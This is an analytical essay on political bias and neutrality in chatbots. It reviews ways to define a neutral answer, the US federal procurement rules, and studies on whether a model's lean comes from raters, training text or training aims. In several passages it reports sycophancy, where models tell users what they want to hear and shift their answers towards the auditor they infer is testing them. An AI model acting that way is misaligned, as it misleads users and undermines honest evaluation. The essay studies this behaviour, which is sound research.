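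The graders also differed on what counts as engaging with a request. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

### Room for every view

Another definition treats an answer as neutral, or at least fair, if everyone with a reasonable view can find that view in it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned this definition into a score in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as open to discussion. They recruited 1,208 Americans, who wrote down their own views on some of 60 questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented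 their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. An answer covers a view if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4, and the score is the share of views covered.

They found six distinct views on gun control. An answer that represented only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each view were weighted by its share of supporters, the same answer would score about 0.66. The models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted measure. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score only to 0.69.

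Covering more views does not necessarily make an answer look less slanted. For the seven models and 15 questions in both studies, the models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted to the readers recruited by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, this could easily be chance. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: a bland, centrist answer can avoid visible slant by leaving out minority views.

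The four definitions would probably treat the three earlier replies about police budgets (the two-sided answer, the case for a cut and the refusal) as follows.

| Definition | Who judges | Both sides | Case for a cut | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slant that readers perceive | Members of the public | Neutral | Slanted to the left | Possibly neutral |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Claude | Passes if the mirrored question gets an equally good reply | Passes if the mirrored question gets an equally strong case against | Counted separately as a refusal |
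| None of OpenAI's five faults | GPT-5 thinking | Passes | Fails, unless the user asked for one side | Fails, unless there is a valid reason |
| All main views included | People who hold each view | Covers two views, of perhaps five or six | Covers one | Covers none |

Guidelines that said only "prefer the neutral answer" could therefore lead to the fragmentation that Coyne describes, even among careful raters.

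### Can any answer be fully neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that complete neutrality does not exist, so no definition will capture it. An answer midway between left and right still takes a political position, a moderate one. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks highly. No one could confirm that a developer had achieved neutrality, because an answer's effects are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to know. They add that the training text and the people who take part in RLHF may be biased, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

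These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but some answers can still be more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a chatbot can refuse, talk about something related, present all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as biased. Across a whole system, a developer can treat every user alike, mirror each user's politics, or publish the system's known biases. The eighth way is a market of chatbots with different biases, where users can choose among them as readers choose among newspapers.

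Each of these approaches has a drawback, and some conflict with each other. A chatbot can't both treat all users alike and mirror their politics. Refusing to answer could keep people from learning their rights. Talking about something related may not be neutral either. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies that the current share is 30%, some readers will take this as approval of the figure.

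Fisher and colleagues also tested several models and found that GPT-4o presented multiple views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, whereas DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own. Yet in the same year, readers in the slant study saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted. The two studies used different questions, but an answer can also mention both sides and still make clear to readers which one it favours.

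### Maximum equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that neutrality in conflict mediation exists so that both sides keep trusting the mediator, and that a chatbot should likewise be a source that opponents can share. They therefore define the neutral answer by how much the two sides approve of it.

The researchers measure each answer's average approval on each side of an issue. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest difference in approval between the two sides. The researchers call this *maximum equal approval*. Both steps are needed because the first alone could allow an answer that delighted one side and infuriated the other,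 and the second alone could allow one that everyone hated equally.

They tested the definition on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and police funding. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. One neutral question was "What is your opinion on social workers replacing the police?" They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in total. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced answer that combined the two, with a paragraph of equal length for each and a closing sentence or two on the trade-offs.

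The 7,434 participants, all in the US, each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then said how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". This produced 208,152 ratings, which the researchers released as a dataset called PARETO. On their scale, 0 means strong disagreement, 0.5 means neither agreement nor disagreement, 0.75 means agreement and 1 means strong agreement. The average approval scores across all 20 issues were:

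| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Does another answer score higher on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | No |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | No |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | No |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | Yes (Claude) |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | No |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | Yes (balanced, Claude, Gemini) |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | Yes (GPT default) |
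| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | No |

GPT's default answers lean liberal, with a gap of 0.12. Grok's default answers and the balanced answers each have a gap of 0.01. But conservatives and liberals both prefer the balanced answers to Grok's by 0.08, so the first step eliminates Grok's. Five kinds of answer remain on the frontier, and the balanced kind has by far the smallest gap.

These averages only illustrate the definition, because the study picks the neutral answer separately for each issue. It picked the balanced answer on 12 of the 20 issues, the default answers of GPT and Gemini on three each, and Claude's on two. Averages can also hide leans that cancel out. Grok's answers leaned liberal on abortion and affirmative action and conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy, so its average looks much more even than its answers on particular issues. Most of the other models leaned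 liberal on average, but on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most default answers got more approval from the conservative side.

Stray and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about an issue can often agree on a good answer. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, which is encouraging, though 0.60 is closer to indifference than to agreement. About 186 people, split between the two sides, rated each kind of answer on each issue, so some of the narrower wins could be due to chance. The participants' politics also didn't fit neatly on one scale. Most held a mix of liberal and conservative positions, and views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the usual left–right divide. That is a good reason to define the sides by issue, whereas most other tests define them by party.

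### The pull towards one's own side

Raters gave the highest approval, about 0.75, to answers that argued for their own side. Approval of the balanced answer was about 8% lower on average, but the drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell 14% on police funding. Because both sides got equal space, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. That may be right, but equal space doesn't guarantee equally good arguments, and conservatives may have found their paragraph on abortion weak.

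This creates a problem for a developer that trains on people's approval. If it averaged the scores of equal numbers of raters from each side, the balanced answer would score about 0.69 and each one-sided answer about 0.61. GPT's liberal-leaning default would overtake the balanced answer if more than about 73% of the raters were on the liberal side, and the conservative case would overtake it if more than about 78% were on the conservative side. So on the average issue, a pool has to be quite lopsided before a one-sided answer wins, though on abortion fewer conservatives would be enough for the conservative case to win. It is hard to know whether any company's pool is that lopsided, since OpenAI, for one, did not publish its InstructGPT raters' political views.

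Raters' preference for agreement can also make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2023 study by Sharma and others, in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. If raters write their own prompts and reward answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to favour answers that agree with whoever is asking, which produces a chatbot whose politics change with the user. If they rate answers to other people's questions, as in PARETO, the reward model would instead learn to favour the raters' side, which gives the chatbot a steady political lean.

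Sycophancy also makes political slant harder to measure. Many researchers give chatbots political questionnaires, which usually place the leading models on the left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) shows that part of this result comes from models adapting their answers to the kind of person they infer is asking. A left-wing result may therefore partly reflect a model's agreement with the researcher it infers is testing it.

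In Hall's study, however, Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers scored as unslanted than to answers slanted towards either party, which counts against the idea that people simply reward agreement. The two findings may be compatible, because people more easily see an answer as unslanted if they agree with it. The wording of the question matters too. When PARETO's participants judged whether an answer was fair, instead of whether they approved of it, they rated the balanced answer no more than 2% lower on average than their own side's. A developer that wants neutral answers might do well to have its raters judge fairness.

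### False balance and matters of fact

One participant disliked the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Critics call it false balance when an answer gives two positions equal standing although one has much better support. Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each person to decide. In PARETO, people strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. But when they disliked a balanced answer, they complained of false balance 10% of the time, compared with 6% for default answers.

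Stray and colleagues limit their definition to questions of value, such as whether the government should tax carbon, and exclude questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The two are not always easy to separate, since a view on carbon taxes depends partly on what one thinks they achieve. The researchers still expect approval to favour accurate answers, because people on each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They haven't tested this, and it seems doubtful where both sides share a false belief.

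They also have to decide which positions count as sides. They suggest including a position if enough people hold it, however good or bad its arguments are. If an answer has room for four positions, for example, any like-minded group that makes up a quarter of the population would have a claim to one. They allow exceptions, such as incitement to violence. This rule is clear, but it makes neutrality depend on which population one surveys, so an answer that is neutral in Texas might not be neutral in Sweden.

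Equal approval is a contestable standard. If 80% of people are on one side of an issue, the other 20% still have the same influence over which answer counts as neutral. Stray and colleagues see this as a protection for minorities, and as a partial reply to the charge that formal equality just preserves existing power. The standard also favors a side that rates harshly. If conservatives distrusted chatbots and marked every answer down, an answer would have to please them more and liberals less to get equal scores, so the answer that counts as neutral would shift in their direction. The near-equal scores for the balanced answer suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in PARETO, but it could become one if people knew that their ratings would shape a chatbot.

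### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Companies that want to sell language models to the US federal government now have to meet a neutrality requirement. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an "ideological dogma". DEI at work is also one of the 20 contested issues in PARETO, so the order takes a side on a question for which the study seeks an answer that both sides can accept.

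The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how agencies should apply the order in December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), every new contract for a language model must include the two principles, and an agency can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct violations. Agencies must request at least four things from suppliers:

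- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, the known risks and the test results
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about system prompts, content filters, training steps that affect factual accuracy, and the results and methods of the supplier's own bias tests. OMB does not define a neutral answer or say who should judge one. Its only example of a method is testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which resembles Anthropic's approach. A supplier could therefore satisfy an agency with a test it designed itself and graded with its own model. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises this reliance on self-evaluation and calls for independent tests. She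 also points out that agencies have to amend existing contracts only where practicable, although most of the large developers already had contracts.

The Pentagon followed with a memo on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the memo makes compliance mandatory and supplies template language for requests to suppliers and for contracts. Officials can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. OMB had exempted national security systems from its requirements but encouraged agencies to apply them to those systems where possible.

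Neither OMB's guidance nor Harper's account of the Pentagon memo mentions raters. The guidance does let agencies ask about any training or development that took place outside the United States, including the type of activity and the country, which could reveal whether a supplier had answers rated abroad. But agencies don't have to ask, and OMB's list does not include who the raters were, what their guidelines said or how the company combined their votes. Fisher and colleagues go further and propose a "political nutrition label", which could describe the make-up of the teams that provide human feedback.

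The omission matters because the order forbids only intentional bias. If most of a company's raters happened to lean the same way and its chatbot came to share their lean, the company could say it never intended this. Written guidelines would be some of the best evidence of what it intended. An agency could read xAI's reported instruction that its tutors look for "woke ideology", for example, as an attempt to remove a bias or to add one, and would need to see the full document to judge. The cards that suppliers must provide can be far less specific. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which Hickok quotes, mentions raters only in a general list of data sources, which includes information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

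## Does a chatbot's political lean come from its raters or from its training text?

The federal order forbids only intentional bias, so it matters where a lean comes from. Suppose a chatbot tends to favour cutting police budgets. Its raters may have rewarded that view because they held it, or because the company's guidelines led them to. The base model may have learned from more articles in favour of cuts than against them. The usual aims of training, to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, may also favour the left whatever the politics of the people involved.

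More than one of these explanations could be true. They are hard to tell apart because they mostly predict the same result, a chatbot that leans left, and few researchers have been able to change one factor while holding the others fixed.

### Before and after human feedback

Much of the suspicion of raters goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using a scale on which 1 meant a perfect match.

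The base models best matched moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's models with feedback training best matched liberals, the well-educated and the wealthy. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives. The later text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, especially conservatives, scoring 0.721 and 0.683. One reason for the lower scores is that it typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden, and no large group of people is that unanimous. As the formula with β showed, preference training can turn a modest majority into a near certainty, so it could produce this result without raters holding extreme views.

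Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups the tuned models matched best resembled the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warned against concluding that they had recovered the raters' opinions, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models. Another reason for caution is that most of the InstructGPT raters were not American, so American polls are an odd way to measure their views. The researchers also noted that almost none of these raters were over 65 and that the tuned models represented this age group poorly, but the base models, which had no raters, represented it poorly too.

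The main problem with comparing a base model to a finished one is that the comparison measures the combined effect of the company's example answers, choice of prompts, guidelines and rankings. AI21's tuned model kept roughly the same pattern as the base models, which suggests that feedback training doesn't move every model towards liberals.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, separated two of these steps. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models first on example answers and then on preference data. During training, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. The example answers had a large effect. On immigration, training a Llama model on conversations between real users and GPT-3.5 raised its probability of a neutral reply by 0.38. Training the same model instead on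 a synthetic set of instructions and answers left that probability about the same and raised its probability of a supportive reply by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference data then does little to change models' stances, because the chosen and rejected answers usually express similar values. If both answers about the police budget are two-sided, a rater's choice between them doesn't favor either position. This conclusion may understate the effect, since preference training raised support for climate action by 0.20 with one algorithm and 0.27 with another. When the researchers built preference data with a clear contrast in values, it could shift the models' stances considerably.

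*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a case where the preference stage did matter. One version of the open model OLMo 3.1 had no special preference for harmless options as a base model or after training on example answers, but that preference rose sharply after training on preference data. A related model, whose preference data ranked the quality of reasoning rather than the assistant's conduct, showed no such rise. Preference data can therefore instil a value if it includes comparisons relevant to that value. But both studies varied the data and not the people who judged it, so neither shows how much a rater's own politics contributed.

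### What the starting model contributes

The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" described earlier comes from a larger test by Christian and colleagues of ten reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. The test used words that psychologists had sorted into *agency*, which concerns individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). Each reward model scored these words as answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world.

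When ranking words for the best thing, the Llama-based models placed agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This suggests the scores reflect something like values, since a model that simply gave familiar words higher scores would rank them high in both cases.

The difference, measured by Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), was between 0.40 and 0.43. The two groups differed clearly, but their scores overlapped a great deal. If the scores followed two bell curves, a random score from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference was easier to see among the top-scoring words. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten contained five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten contained 3.67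 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The researchers traced the split to the pretrained models, which already assigned different probabilities to the two kinds of word. Direct preference optimization relies on a link between probabilities and rewards, and they used this link to calculate the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. When they gave little weight to words that neither model would produce, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" had a higher reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried.

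In the controlled runs, which trained the Llama and Gemma reward models on the same 77,000 or so comparisons, the gap between them narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs on a second dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 or more to offset the difference. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000, although that team had used a method that preserves more of the original model.

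This is the best evidence that rankings don't fully determine a reward model's values, because only the starting model varied. But preferring freedom over love is not a political position, and the study did not test whether a left or right lean persists in the same way. The controlled runs also began with versions that Google and Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so some of the difference could come from that training, though the pretrained versions show the same difference. Raters may still influence the models' values, since training on more rankings usually brought the models closer together.

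### Left-leaning text

If the starting model matters, the text it learned from may help explain a chatbot's political lean. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from six datasets used to train the open models OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones.

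The highest ratio in that range, 6.29, comes from the example answers used to fine-tune OLMo 3. The ratio was about 4.5 in the model's preference data and between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pretraining data. The fine-tuning and preference data contained proportionally less political material than the pretraining data, but that material was more one-sided. A developer that wants to know why its model leans left should therefore check the data it assembled itself as well as the web text.

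On a test set of news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true leftward imbalance could be larger. As a check, the researchers also counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, and three of the pretraining datasets again tilted left.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the data with those of the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. A document set with 70 texts for a policy and 30 against would score (70 − 30)/100, or 0.4. They measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each across different wordings. The correlation between data and models averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

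The correlations are not strong evidence that the text caused the models' stances, because each is based on only eight issues. For Falcon, the correlation was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, it was 0.66, and the range included zero.

The eight points also fall largely into two groups. Both the documents and the models tended to support left-wing policies, such as more welfare, and to oppose right-wing ones, such as tighter migration rules. Any two things that lean left will correlate highly on such a list, so a model that got its whole lean from left-wing raters would still correlate highly with the documents.

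The correlation also doesn't show that each model follows its own training data, because the pretraining datasets correlated with each other at 0.96 on average. OLMo's base model correlated at 0.92 with its own dataset. If that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate with the other dataset at 0.77 or more, even though it never trained on it. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associative and don't show that changing the data would change the model.

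OLMo's base model, which had not yet been trained on raters' rankings, already leaned in the same political direction as the finished model. That would be hard to explain by raters alone, though base models answer political questions inconsistently.

### Base models that look neutral

Other researchers have found base models close to the centre. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction training moved such models to the left, and calls preference training the leading explanation for why different companies' models give similar political answers. It adds that Chinese and Western models converge when asked in German, and takes this as evidence against training text as the cause. That evidence is weak if large text collections all lean the same way, as Ceron and colleagues found for English, because similar text could also produce similar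 models.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) make a stronger case that bias can arise after pretraining. They gave seven base models and their chat versions descriptions of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and made each model choose which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and the order of the names, and asked which country had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of choosing the first answer would not look like a preference.

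Six of the seven base models were nearly neutral. Alibaba's Qwen changed the most, from close to even on China in its base version to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1 in its chat version. In six of the seven families, training moved the model in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country, with the Western models becoming less favourable to China. Seven families is a small sample, and a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight, though the change within Qwen is much harder to dismiss.

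The paper's title attributes the political lean to "the humans", which is a stronger claim than the study's design supports. Alibaba's raters may have favoured China, but the company could also have asked for pro-China answers in its guidelines or included them in its example conversations. Bladon and Bent also accept that the base models may have had leanings that a forced choice did not reveal.

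A base model could look centrist on average while taking a side nearly every time, because its many leanings cancel out. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences, before and after its post-training. The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. After post-training, the model gave balanced summaries of the political topics. Tam found that it still represented partisan differences internally, so post-training had changed how it answered more than what it could represent.

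Tam suggests that other studies may have found a left lean because their tests force a model to agree or disagree. This may explain part of the lean, but it can't explain all of it, because the Americans in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study read answers in ordinary prose and still saw most of them as left-leaning.

### A left lean without anyone's opinions

If raters' politics were the only source of the lean, it should disappear when a reward model learns from facts. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic in a similar style. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

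The researchers then trained new reward models on four sets of true and false statements, on topics such as science and everyday facts. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia with each set. In eleven of the twelve combinations, left-leaning political statements still scored higher than right-leaning ones. The larger models usually leaned further left.

Political content in the facts doesn't seem to explain the lean. At most about 2% of any dataset touched on politics, and Fulay and colleagues removed that part before training. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared habits of wording, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model based only on short sequences of words reproduced the lean for only one of the four datasets. They did not determine the cause.

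The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that the truth leans left. The models trained on facts leaned left most strongly on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about values. Their lean on climate change, where there is a scientific consensus, was not clearly larger than their general lean. On taxation and the death penalty, they preferred the conservative statements. Another possible explanation, though nobody has shown that it is the cause, is that the base model already associated certain political positions with reliable-sounding text and that training for truthfulness strengthened this association. Ceron and colleagues later found about two and a half left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in Pythia's pretraining data.

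Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with the groups in the American polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and the result fits poorly with a simple left lean. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and matched people earning under $30,000 comparatively well. They poorly matched groups with more extreme political views on either side. The order of the groups was fairly similar across models, and telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group barely improved its match with that group.

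Both studies tested the reward model UltraRM, so differences between their tests must account for at least some of the disagreement. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two partisan statements scored higher. Elle converted the scores for all the options in a poll question into probabilities and compared these with the spread of people's answers. If a reward model scores the options almost equally, the probabilities come out nearly even, which will tend to match a group with divided opinions better than one that mostly agrees. The match with less-educated Southerners may therefore be weak evidence of a political lean, and it doesn't show that the raters were Southerners.

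Reward models may also learn less about their raters than one would expect. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for what explains whether a reward model predicts a rater's choice correctly. In PRISM, a dataset with detailed information about its raters, their characteristics helped only modestly. The strongest factor was which chatbot had written each answer. In a second dataset the raters' characteristics mattered more, mainly because people with less education, most of whom had joined in a separate round of recruitment, made choices that the reward model found hard to predict. (The next section takes up how ratings differ between groups.)

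### Do the aims themselves lean left?

A lean could come from the goals of training even if the raters were balanced and the text was too. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that this is not only possible but unavoidable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train chatbots to avoid harm and to tell the truth.
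2. In practice, avoiding harm means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are priorities of the left.
3. Telling the truth means following the evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right are more likely to reject.
4. The aims leave out values that conservatives emphasise more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
5. A model that meets the aims will therefore lean left, and anyone who tries to remove the lean is working against honesty and harmlessness.

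The argument has some appeal because it explains why models from rival companies, with different raters, lean the same way. It also fits Buyl and colleagues' finding that raters looking for harm in Anthropic's data usually favored the principles against racism and cruelty over the one protecting free speech.

But the fourth step undermines the conclusion. If companies left out loyalty and authority, they could have included them, so the lean would follow from their choice of aims and not from alignment as such. Hagendorff observes that current guidelines contain no instruction to honour authority or tradition, which is an argument that guidelines matter.

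Raters or companies also have to decide who is being harmed before the aim of avoiding harm can push a chatbot in either political direction. Someone who expects a smaller police budget to lead to more violent crime will regard an answer that argues for cuts as harmful. Opponents of abortion believe that it harms a child. People on both sides of these debates want to avoid harm but disagree about who suffers it.

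The argument about honesty applies only to some topics. A truthful chatbot should say that vaccines are effective, and some people on the right may see that as bias. But someone can know all the facts about the death penalty and either support or oppose abolishing it. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues in support of the argument and suggests that scientific consensus probably explains their result. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a lean that was strongest on labour unions.

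GPT-5.4, a commercial model with the usual safety training, wrote PARETO's balanced answers, which conservatives and liberals approved of almost equally. Such a model can evidently still write answers that neither side regards as slanted towards the other, at least when someone asks it to. Hagendorff objects that neutrality would amount to moral relativism or indifference to harm, but a chatbot can refuse to help with violence and still set out both sides of a tax debate.

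Grok offers weaker evidence. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play conversations on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged about −8, which was not statistically different from the centre. xAI had wanted an "anti-woke" chatbot, so a company's intentions do seem able to change a chatbot's lean. Hagendorff could reply that Grok's score came from being less harmless, and its pro-Nazi posts of July 2025 would support that reply. The comparison also can't show whether xAI's tutors, its guidelines for them or its system prompt made the difference.

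A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. Aims that stress avoiding harm and being fair, as most companies now interpret them, probably push chatbots somewhat to the left on topics such as discrimination. Part of this effect would come through the raters, who apply the aims when they rank answers, so this explanation overlaps with the one about raters.

### What each design can attribute to raters

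| Design | Study | What it can say about raters |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a model before and after all later training | Santurkar and colleagues; Bladon and Bent | They are one possible cause, along with example answers and company rules |
| Measure stances after each stage | Bhatia and colleagues | How far one set of rankings moved the model, but not whose politics were responsible |
| Use identical rankings on different starting models | Christian and colleagues | Their rankings can leave some existing differences in place |
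| Correlate stances in the text and the model | Ceron and colleagues | Nothing, since left-leaning raters could produce the same correlation |
| Train a reward model on facts only | Fulay and colleagues | A left lean can arise without their opinions, though they may add to it |
| Compare reward models with opinion polls | Elle | Whose answers the scores resemble, who need not be the people who did the rating |

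To measure how raters affect a chatbot's political lean, researchers would have to change only the raters. Two groups with known and different politics would rank the same answers to the same prompts under the same guidelines, and the researchers would train a copy of the same base model on each group's rankings. Any difference between the two chatbots larger than the chance variation between training runs would then come from the raters.

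Repeating this with a second base model would show how the raters' influence compares with the base model's. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used a similar design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. It swapped the instruction data between two base models and found that the biases mostly stayed with the base model. Political leanings may behave differently. A third comparison, with two versions of the guidelines, would separate the raters' views from the company's and bring the total to eight chatbots. Academics could run these comparisons with small open models, but only the companies could run them with the base models and rankings behind their own commercial chatbots.

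## How much does a judgement of harm depend on who gives it?

When two raters disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, they may come from groups that tend to see harm differently, such as men and women, or from the same group but have different values. One of them may also have no settled view and would have marked the answer differently on another day.

If groups judge harm differently, a company should recruit from more of them. If people within each group disagree, it needs more raters, whatever their background. If individuals have no settled view, extra raters mostly add noise, and the company would do better to change the question. Ordinary training data rarely shows which of these is happening. OpenAI had only one vote for most InstructGPT comparisons, and a single vote is compatible with any of the three.

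### Differences between groups

Researchers who study abusive language were finding differences between groups of annotators before ChatGPT existed. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) describes two online studies with politically diverse participants. Conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Which political side was more sensitive therefore depended on the text.

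Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) therefore had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They aimed for equal numbers of raters from each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. For a second set of 990 conversations, they recruited 173 raters in the United States and India.

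Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models on different groups' ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot answers to prompts about gender and rated each one for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Many of the prompts were provocative, including one that asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from an open model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy.

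About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and they disagreed 85.3% of the time, counting any difference, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random would disagree about 96% of the time by the same measure. Complete agreement was rare, but the 85.3% figure is little guide to how far apart the ratings were.

### What the percentages mean

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The figure comes from an ordinal regression, a method for ratings that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. The researchers first merged the five options into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". They then estimated how group membership changes the odds of a higher rating when country, age and the other recorded traits stay the same, so the figure doesn't mean that men's scores were 18% lower.

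Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of women agree that an answer is toxic, their odds of agreeing are 1. Men's odds are 18% lower, at 0.82, so 0.82/1.82, or about 45%, of men agree. The table shows the same conversion for the other clear differences.

| Group and comparison | Quality | Change in odds | Share who agree, if half of the comparison group does |
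|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypically biased | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive | +28% | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Sensitive | +58% | 61% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
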